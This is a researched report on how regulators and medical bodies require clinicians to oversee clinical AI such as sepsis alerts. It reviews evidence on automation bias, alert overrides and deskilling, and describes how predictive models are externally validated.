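Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Criterion 4 helps determine whether FDA regulates a product. A developer that judges its own product to meet all four criteria need not submit anything to FDA, so no outside expert checks whether the labeling is complete or the validation figures are correct. The expectation that a clinician will review the software replaces the regulator's review, although the clinician has far less time and sees only what the developer discloses.

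The exemption makes sense for software like the kidney product. A doctor who can see the guideline and how it applies is in much the same position as one who looks it up in a textbook, which FDA does not regulate. The comparison is much weaker for a predictive model, which is based mostly on statistical evidence. A doctor who reads that a model has 80% sensitivity cannot tell at the bedside whether the true figure is 50%. A regulator, or a hospital with its own test data, is equipped to check such a claim.

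Criterion 4 has also mattered more since January 2026, when FDA relaxed its policy on single recommendations, because more products now depend on the developer's judgment that clinicians can review them. After the federal disclosure rule for record vendors ends, FDA's labeling list will still cover much of the same information. But the list is not binding, and a developer that omits information will face consequences only if FDA notices and decides to act.

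### The developer's and the hospital's duties under the AI Act

In the EU, promising human review does not exempt a model from outside assessment, and the AI Act will add oversight duties. The May 2026 political agreement on the Digital Omnibus kept medical devices subject to both the AI Act and device law. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the agreement also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Device law contains little about how a person can override software, so the oversight duties are probably not the first requirements the Commission would limit.

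Article 14 addresses the developer, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The developer can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

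- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state

A nurse can easily override a sepsis alert by dismissing it, but stopping the model is harder. It screens the whole hospital, so a ward nurse cannot sensibly switch it off, and someone with the authority to do so has to be reachable at night. Staff who have come to expect alerts also need to know when the model is off, or they may be reassured when none appear.

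The provision on automation bias is fairly weak because it requires the developer only to help users remain aware of the bias, not to prevent it. On a narrow reading, a warning in the instructions might be enough, but the general duty to make oversight effective suggests that the developer should also consider how the screen presents a score. The difference matters because experiments have found that clinicians who know about a tool's limits can still follow its errors.

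The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, which here means the hospital. The hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that the model presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them, and tell staff and their representatives before introducing the system.

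The word "support" is the closest the article comes to requiring that clinicians have time for oversight. A hospital would struggle to claim that it supports a nurse who has twelve patients and gets an alert every few minutes, but the Act sets no staffing level and lets the hospital organize its own resources.

The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage but not prediction on a ward. An EU hospital may therefore have to tell its nurses about a new sepsis model but not its patients, at least under this law.

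### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including patients, a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorizes and explicit consent. These exceptions are narrower for health data, which a hospital may use in such a decision only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards are required in either case.

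Most hospitals would say that a doctor or nurse makes the decision, so Article 22 does not apply. European data protection authorities accept this only if the human involvement is real. Their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the outcome and who considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result does not meet this standard.

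The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated a score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose staff nearly always follow a model. A court might not agree, because clinicians usually have other evidence, and an alert that leads a nurse to look at a patient may not have a significant enough effect on the patient.

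The argument is stronger where a score determines who gets any attention. Suppose a hospital uses a readmission model to choose which patients a nurse will phone after discharge. The nurse exercises judgment about the patients on the list, but perhaps nobody considers the patients left off it. If a call matters to their health, the decision not to call them looks very much like an automated one.

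The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new version, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act relaxes the rules for many automated decisions but keeps tight limits on those that use health data.

Like criterion 4, these data protection rules let an organization avoid a set of duties by involving a person. A European authority can ask what that person did, whereas criterion 4 covers only what the developer enabled the person to do.

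### What the professional bodies want

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, takes the most demanding position. In a statement adopted in October 2025, it calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect care (WMA, 2025). Doctors and patients must be able to question or override a recommendation, and systems with more risk or autonomy should be better able to explain their output. Doctors should also keep the skills to work without AI.

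Physicians cannot literally follow the WMA's rule on review when a model runs continuously. San Diego's sepsis model scores each patient hourly, so an emergency physician with 15 to 20 patients would have to review a score every three or four minutes. The WMA presumably means only outputs that lead to action. Even under that reading, the hospital's practice does not meet the rule, because the alert goes to a nurse, who can close it without calling a doctor.

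The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US association of doctors, also holds that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", according to its announcement of policies its delegates adopted in June 2026. It wants doctors using decision support to have enough information to make sound decisions, which for some tools may include data sources and a grading of the medical evidence. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA will also press for laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician". An alert that screens every admitted patient fits that requirement poorly, because it starts before any doctor has asked for it, though it is debatable whether such an alert counts as semi-autonomous.

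The AMA has spent much of 2026 considering how far software could go beyond that role. In March, members proposed in AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026) that the association draft model laws against substituting AI for physicians in prescribing or managing care, and against licensing AI "providers". In June the delegates asked for a study of licensing. An October framework for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, seems more open. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reports that such systems would have to earn clinical authority. By November the association had settled the narrower question of licensing, and AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* rules out AI.

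The American College of Physicians, the US specialty society for internal medicine, says in its 2024 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*, that AI should complement the reasoning of "physicians and other clinicians" rather than replace it. That wording includes nurses more readily than the WMA's does. The College also wants patients and clinicians to know, when possible, that AI is likely to play a part in treatment decisions, and it asks developers to design tools that reduce clinicians' workload. It is hard to increase review while reducing workload, and the paper does not specify how long a review should take.

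In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, applies its general code, *Good medical practice*, to AI. Doctors remain responsible for decisions they make using it and must work within their competence. This gives them a strong reason to question a doubtful score, but no power over the developer or right to see how the model performed in testing.

### State laws on who decides

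US states regulate the practice of medicine, and several have passed laws that reserve particular decisions for licensed professionals. The best-known of these laws apply to insurers. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions, and the state can inspect the tools.

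Since September 2025, a practitioner in Texas may use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations, but must review all records the AI creates, following standards set by the state medical board, and must tell patients about its use. For psychotherapy, an Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan the AI generates.

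These laws would have little effect on a typical sepsis or readmission model. The California act covers payment, the Illinois act covers therapy, and it is unclear whether a risk score in the chart is a record that AI "created" under the Texas law. Meanwhile, Utah has approved a pilot of autonomous prescribing. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded in *The Salt Lake Tribune* that patients must be able to trust that such technologies are "subject to meaningful oversight", as Henry reports.

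### Where the requirements differ

| | What the clinician must be told | Powers | Time | Check that review happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, criterion 4 | Purpose, inputs, development data, test results, missing values | To reach an independent judgment | Enough for review, so no urgent uses | None |
| AI Act | Abilities and limits, automation bias, how to interpret output | To disregard, override or stop | Not stated, but the hospital must give "support" | Logs, but no duty to compare them with decisions |
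| GDPR, Article 22 | Not stated | To change the decision | Not stated | Authorities can investigate |
| WMA | Output that the user can understand | Final authority over all outputs | Before the output affects care | Tracking of recommendations against decisions |
| AMA | Enough for a sound decision, such as data sources | To direct autonomous tools | Not stated | Disclosure by insurers, but no such demand on doctors |
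| Texas | Not stated | To use AI within the scope of a license | Not stated | The state can penalize violations |

The rules differ most clearly on who may do the reviewing. The WMA wants a physician, and the AMA wants a physician-led team. FDA's term "health care professional" includes registered and licensed practical nurses, and the AI Act allows anyone with the right competence, training and authority. For sepsis, the broader view seems more practical, because requiring every alert to go to a physician could delay treatment.

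The bodies also disagree about whether software may ever act alone. The WMA accepts that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, as long as a human is accountable, but this is hard to reconcile with its demand that a physician review every output. The AMA would keep autonomous tools under the treating physician's direction. The AI Act does not forbid autonomy in medicine but requires stronger oversight as autonomy and risk increase.

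The rules require little checking of a system's results or of clinicians' review of them. The AI Act requires two qualified people to confirm a result separately only when a system identifies a person from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd. A hospital's logs may show that a nurse dismissed an alert, but not whether the nurse thought about it first. The AMA wants health plans to disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed a decision to deny care, and wants the tools they use audited at least yearly. It makes no similar demand about its own members' review of clinical recommendations.

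The WMA goes furthest, because it wants hospitals to track how AI recommendations relate to final decisions. The same statement forbids using data about clinicians to penalize them, and allows other uses only for purposes they have agreed to. This is a reasonable protection against surveillance, and staff who feared punishment might click whatever looked safest. But a hospital could then discover that a doctor approves every AI recommendation and have no remedy except training.

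Such tracking would require few resources, and some of the results would be easy to interpret. At San Diego about one alert in five was correct, so a team that started sepsis treatment after nearly every alert could not have been reviewing the alerts very carefully. Missed cases are harder to track. When the model raises no alert, there is no recommendation to compare with the clinician's decision, so a hospital can find these errors only by looking for patients who developed sepsis without a warning.

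## Do clinicians catch a model's errors?

Oversight rules are based on the assumption that clinicians who see a wrong output will usually recognize it and act accordingly. But automation bias can lead them to make errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice such as a false sepsis alert, and errors of omission, in which they miss something the software did not flag, such as a septic patient who scored below the threshold.

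To avoid an error of commission, a clinician needs evidence about the patient that did not come from the model, and time to look at it. The alert identifies which patient to check, but to catch an omission, somebody has to examine the patients the model did not flag. In the earlier example with 5% prevalence, there were 8,650 such patients among 10,000 admissions, and 100 of them had sepsis.

### Following wrong advice

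In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, a model would lower accuracy overall if it were biased for more than about one patient in five.

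Some radiologists followed wrong suggestions even more readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% and 46% correctly.

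The gap overstates the damage somewhat, because correct suggestions probably helped raise the higher figures. Sánchez also objects that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often. But the radiologists still followed many of the wrong suggestions, even though an error rate of 12 in 40 gave them good reason to become suspicious.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan that tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnoses. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice, a difference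 of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. All participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course did not fully protect these physicians from automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. This matters for the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on making users aware of this bias.

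Doctors caught most of the errors in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and said whether to stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme underdoses or overdoses.

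The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones, so their sensitivity for unsafe recommendations was 83% and their specificity was 71%. If 5 in every 100 recommendations were unsafe, the doctors would stop about 4 of those and 28 safe ones.

Several features of the simulation made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were far outside normal practice, the doctors had already chosen their own doses, and they were under no time pressure. Even so, two junior doctors gave in to the nurse when she argued for following the unsafe advice. A pneumonia prediction that is 30 points too high is less obvious than an extreme dose, which probably explains much of the difference between this result and the one Jabbour and colleagues found.

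The experiment closest to a ward alert is in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. They always saw vital signs and laboratory results, and in some conditions they also saw the predicted chance of an emergency. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the most accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and the most misleading ones reduced it by more than 100%. Performance fell even though the data that contradicted a wrong prediction were on the same screen. Most participants were students, so experienced nurses might be misled less often.

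*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, likewise found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. The total harm also depends on how often the advice is wrong, so these findings don't show that models usually do harm. In a randomized crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked with and without a real model. They lost accuracy after seeing its output in 0.6% of observations, including only 0.2% in which they adopted a wrong answer from the model.

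Clinicians using an accurate model may be quite willing to follow its errors but rarely encounter one. Most sepsis alerts, by contrast, are false. Staff know this from experience, so they may be more likely to dismiss the correct ones.

### Missing what the model did not flag

Researchers have studied omissions less, and mostly in breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's national screening program examine 60 sets of mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

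The readers handled false prompts better. On 14 cases without cancer that the tool had marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Each mark came with a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a low score may have reassured them. Alternatively, the readers may have recalled fewer women in the second round for some unrelated reason, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The study cannot fully rule this out because every reader did the unaided round first.

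The study also tracked readers' eye movements. On the cases with missed cancers, readers fixated 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, concludes from the eye-tracking results that the readers' visual search "contracted", but the change was small. Sensitivity fell by almost half, so in many cases the readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

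In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the software read each mammogram first and a radiologist read it second. The radiologists missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 observations. The software had also missed 32 of these and had flagged the other 13, but the radiologists dismissed those flags. The 32 shared misses show how many of the software's errors a second reader can leave uncorrected when the same cases are difficult for both. They do not measure automation bias, because some of the cancers may have been too subtle for anyone to find.

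A radiologist has to look at every mammogram, whether or not the software marks it, but a ward nurse has no duty to look for sepsis in a patient without an alert. The nurse may still notice that the patient is confused or breathing fast. It is hard to infer from mammography how much the absence of a sepsis alert lowers that vigilance, and the lowered vigilance may well be the more dangerous effect.

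### Explanations as a remedy

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians are less likely to follow wrong advice when they can see its basis. They showed half of their participants images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. The biased model reduced participants' accuracy by 9.1 points with these explanations and by 11.3 points without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some images clearly showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

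Later work mostly points the same way. The nurses in Ohio saw annotations of the relevant patient data in some conditions, and these had little influence beside the prediction itself. In the intensive care simulation, doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but spent no more attention on its explanations. They did not go back to the patient's chart more often either. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% with explanations added, a further gain that was not significant, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

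*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, a small simulation study, however, found that explanations helped. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and when the AI's output was deliberately wrong, automation bias occurred 36% of the time without explanations and about 17% with them. The explanations highlighted an area of the image, which a breast specialist can inspect and reject. Most of the clinicians in the pneumonia study were not radiologists and may have been less able to judge a highlighted X-ray. This fits the observation in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check.

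Language models can also explain their answers by citing sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a dermatology assistant that links its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers and sources and could revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their behavior depended strongly on whether they thought at least one source supported the assistant's answer.

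| | A source seemed to support the assistant | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing the answer, so those already convinced by the answer may have rated them too highly. The result is still worrying, because a careful user would check the sources, and in 15 of 23 cases doing so led a physician to give up a correct answer.

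The usual explanation for a sepsis score is a list of the inputs that contributed most to it, as in San Diego. A nurse can use the list to spot an incorrectly entered heart rate, but not to tell whether the model weighs heart rate properly. When the model raises no alert, nobody opens the explanation, so it offers little protection against missed cases.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Clinicians also reject correct advice, and frequent false alerts make this more likely, a problem known as alert fatigue. Most measured override rates come from drug-safety alerts, which follow fixed rules. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Nanji, Slight and colleagues reported in 2014 that outpatient clinicians overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 medication alerts. The researchers judged about half of the overrides they examined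 to be appropriate. Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in the same visit.

Override rates for predictive models are harder to interpret. At San Diego, where one alert in five was correct, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would reject 80% of them. Sánchez warns that a rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept the model's output blindly, that the model is accurate, or that the workflow leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may come from fatigue or from good judgment. Hospitals would learn more from separate override rates for alerts that proved correct and alerts that did not.

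Specialists sometimes ignore good advice even when they are not overwhelmed by alerts. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors examining patients with Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the software, and their confidence stayed high whether the software was right or wrong.

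Efforts to prevent omissions can make fatigue worse. Taib and colleagues want vendors to set thresholds so that fewer cancers go unmarked, because readers can dismiss false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also found reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. In a hospital-wide sepsis system, ward nurses would have to do that extra work.

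### Loss of skill

To catch a model's error, a clinician must be able to do the task without the model. In a 2025 study at four Polish colonoscopy centers, Budzyń and colleagues tested whether that ability declines (Sánchez appraises the study in detail). The centers had introduced software that marks possible polyps during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

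All 19 endoscopists were experienced, and the association remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors. But the 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the study was not randomized. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The endoscopists may have paid less attention when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse.

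A prospective observational study by Okumura and colleagues followed the long-term use of similar software and found that detection did not decline. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. Neither study is strong enough to refute the other. Researchers also disagree about how much a loss of unaided skill would matter. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one expert contrasted the view that nobody should care about the loss if more cancers are found with the risk that biased software, left unsupervised, could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

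The second concern, loss of skill, matters more for oversight because a doctor who has become worse at detection without the software is less able to catch its errors. Sánchez found no other direct evidence on loss of skill, so it remains unknown whether ward staff become worse at recognizing sepsis after years of alerts.

### When clinician and model together do better

People usually perform better with AI than without it, but the two together often do worse than the AI alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarizes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies. But on average, the combination did slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone, and the gap was largest in decision-making tasks.

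In the dermatology study, the assistant's answers were right 87.5% of the time (calculated from the published figures) on the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources. Physicians who used the assistant were right 82.6% of the time across the whole study. They caught some of its errors but also rejected many of its correct answers.

The largest trial with a good result for combining clinicians and AI is MASAI, which randomized more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast screening program to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial shows that AI-supported readers can outperform two readers without AI, but it had no software-only group, so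 it could not test whether they also outperform the software.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study of acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe lung failure), gives a clearer example of physicians and a model doing better together than either did alone. When both read the same chest X-rays, the model was more accurate on the easier ones and physicians were more accurate on the difficult ones. In the combined approach, the model read the X-rays first and passed a case to a physician when its prediction was uncertain.

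This arrangement depends on the model and the physician making different errors, and on the model being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Sánchez suggests that it also depends on the clinician being able to check the output with little effort. A marked area on a mammogram takes seconds to inspect, but checking a complete diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. A sepsis score is probably also hard to check, because confirming it may require blood tests and hours of observation.

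### Proposed remedies

Pesapane, a breast radiologist, advises doctors to form their own reading before they open the AI output, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* explains that marks shown from the start may alter the radiologist's usual search of the image, which reading first preserves. The evidence for deciding first is mixed. Participants in both the intensive care and the dermatology studies decided before seeing the AI output. Those in the intensive care study stopped most unsafe advice, but those in the dermatology study often gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to contradict them. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI output first.

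In a 2026 randomized trial, Everett and colleagues compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians did better in both cases than with conventional resources, and that working together was not automatically better than the AI alone. Having physicians decide first may therefore matter less than its supporters expect. Teaching doctors general habits of self-checking also has a poor record. A 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), found these "cognitive forcing strategies" ineffective at reducing diagnostic bias.

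On a ward, deciding before seeing the model's score would mean that a nurse assesses every patient for sepsis at fixed times. That would catch some cases the model misses, but it would also bring back the work that hospitals hoped the model would save.

Another proposal is to show users how confident the model is. Dratsch suggested this after the mammography experiment, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to Imaging Technology News (2023). *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies, and lists confidence signals among the factors that helped. In three of those 11, there were also problems with clinicians' reliance on the AI, such as over-reliance. The separate effect of showing uncertainty is unclear because the studies often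 changed several features at once, and a confidence figure helps only if it is well calibrated.

Selective alerts use that uncertainty to decide when to show the clinician the model's output. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, radiologists' AUROC rose from 0.83 unaided to 0.84 with AI, whether they used it for every case or only for uncertain ones. Most of that small benefit may therefore come from a limited number of cases. Researchers have tested selective alerts mainly on stored images. If a biased model like the one in the pneumonia study was confident when it was wrong, selective alerts would not have caught its errors.

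Hospitals could also measure how well their staff catch errors. Sánchez proposes regular tests of clinicians working without AI, but says nobody knows how often to hold them or how large a decline they could detect. Morey and colleagues argue that anyone evaluating AI for safety-critical work should test people and software together, on cases where the software performs well, moderately and badly. They did this with cases from ten past patients in a nursing course, so the method is practical for a hospital.

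An audit with known errors seems more promising than waiting for staff to learn from experience. The experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* suggest that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, even when they see patients' outcomes. The audit would show them directly which wrong scores they had accepted. A hospital would have to run it on past records, because a deliberately low score for a current patient could delay treatment.

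## How external validation is done

Clinicians catch only some of a model's errors, so a hospital needs to know how often the model is wrong before staff rely on it. Developers usually overestimate a model's accuracy when they measure it while building the model, so external validation tests the model on new patients.

### Why development data flatter a model

Training fits a model to chance patterns in its data as well as real ones, a problem called overfitting. If patients admitted on Tuesdays happened to develop sepsis more often in the training records, the model may predict a higher risk for every patient admitted on a Tuesday. Its predictions then fit the training records better but are less accurate for other patients.

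Developers can use internal validation to estimate how much overfitting inflates a model's measured performance. In cross-validation, they split the records into five or ten parts, train the model on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Bootstrapping serves a similar purpose but uses repeated random samples. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts muscle injuries in elite soccer players. Its C-statistic fell from 0.64 to 0.59 after bootstrapping corrected for overfitting.

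Internal validation cannot show that a model depends on local practices, because the records held out for testing come from the same place and reflect the same practices. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched factors such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned which scanners and orders went with fractures at those sites. *Utility of artificial intelligence in predicting clinical outcomes of angiographic procedures* raises the same concern about how each institution codes its records.

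A model's inputs can also reveal that a doctor already suspects the condition. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested Epic's model in a Massachusetts hospital system. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 when counting only scores from before staff first ordered a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The AUROC did not fall when the researchers instead used the first blood culture or antibiotic order as the cutoff, so the result depends on which action a tester treats as the first sign of suspicion.

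Accuracy often drops considerably on new patients. Van Calster and Steyerberg's team cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median C-statistic fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data. About a third of that fall arose because the new patients were more like one another, which makes them harder for any model to rank. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of intensive care models, reports that the AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1.

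### Where the new patients come from, and who runs the test

de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, distinguish external validations by how the new patients differ from the old ones. Temporal validation uses later patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Geographic validation uses patients from another hospital or region. Domain validation moves the model to another clinical context, for example from adults to children or from hospitals to nursing homes.

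A hospital that built its own model mainly needs temporal validation, while one that buys a model needs geographic validation. If a model does badly in a new place, its developer may be able to adjust it to local patients. If it does badly in a new domain, the inputs may relate to the outcome differently there, and de Hond and colleagues suggest that such a domain may need a separate model.

Sperrin and colleagues use the term "validation gap" for the difference between the patients in a test and the patients a hospital intends to treat. Their example is T-MACS, a model that estimates the chance of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and tested it in others in the same city. Those results are useful in Manchester but of limited value to a hospital in London, and a later test in Australia and New Zealand adds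 little for either city.

Researchers often accept such a gap because the data are easy to get. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) mention UK Biobank, a large research database that recruited people aged 40 to 69. Testing a model on this database shows little about its accuracy in people of 80, who make up a large share of hospital patients.

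A developer can run any of these tests itself, but it then chooses the hospitals, outcome definition and threshold, and can leave a poor result unpublished. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* points to increasing evidence that devices perform worse for users than their vendors claimed, and calls for independent comparisons. A head-to-head study runs competing products on the same patients, which matters to a buyer because AUROCs from different groups of patients are not comparable.

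Independent testers need access to the model. If it is a regression formula, they can calculate the predictions themselves. But many machine-learning models run only in the developer's software, so outsiders can test them only with the developer's cooperation or through a hospital that has installed the software.

### From a fixed model to a set of predictions

Before looking at any results, the testers fix the model's version, weights, input processing, and threshold, if it has one. Riley and colleagues stress that validation does not involve refitting the model. If the testers adjust the threshold until the results look good, they have used the test data for development and need data from new patients to check the result.

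Next, the validators define which patients to include and what counts as the outcome. The patients should match those the hospital will use the model on, and each input must be available when the prediction is made. A model used before surgery to predict death afterward cannot include blood loss during the operation as an input.

The definition of the outcome can change the result as much as the choice of hospital. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Depending on the definition, they counted between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A vendor's figure and a hospital's may therefore differ even if the model performs identically in both places.

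Testers of a model that runs continuously must also choose which predictions to count, because a model that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces hundreds of scores in a week. Tuttle and colleagues compared two methods on the same patients. The usual method took each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed it, and gave an AUROC of 0.86. The other method checked every hour whether the highest score from the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight, and gave an AUROC of 0.62.

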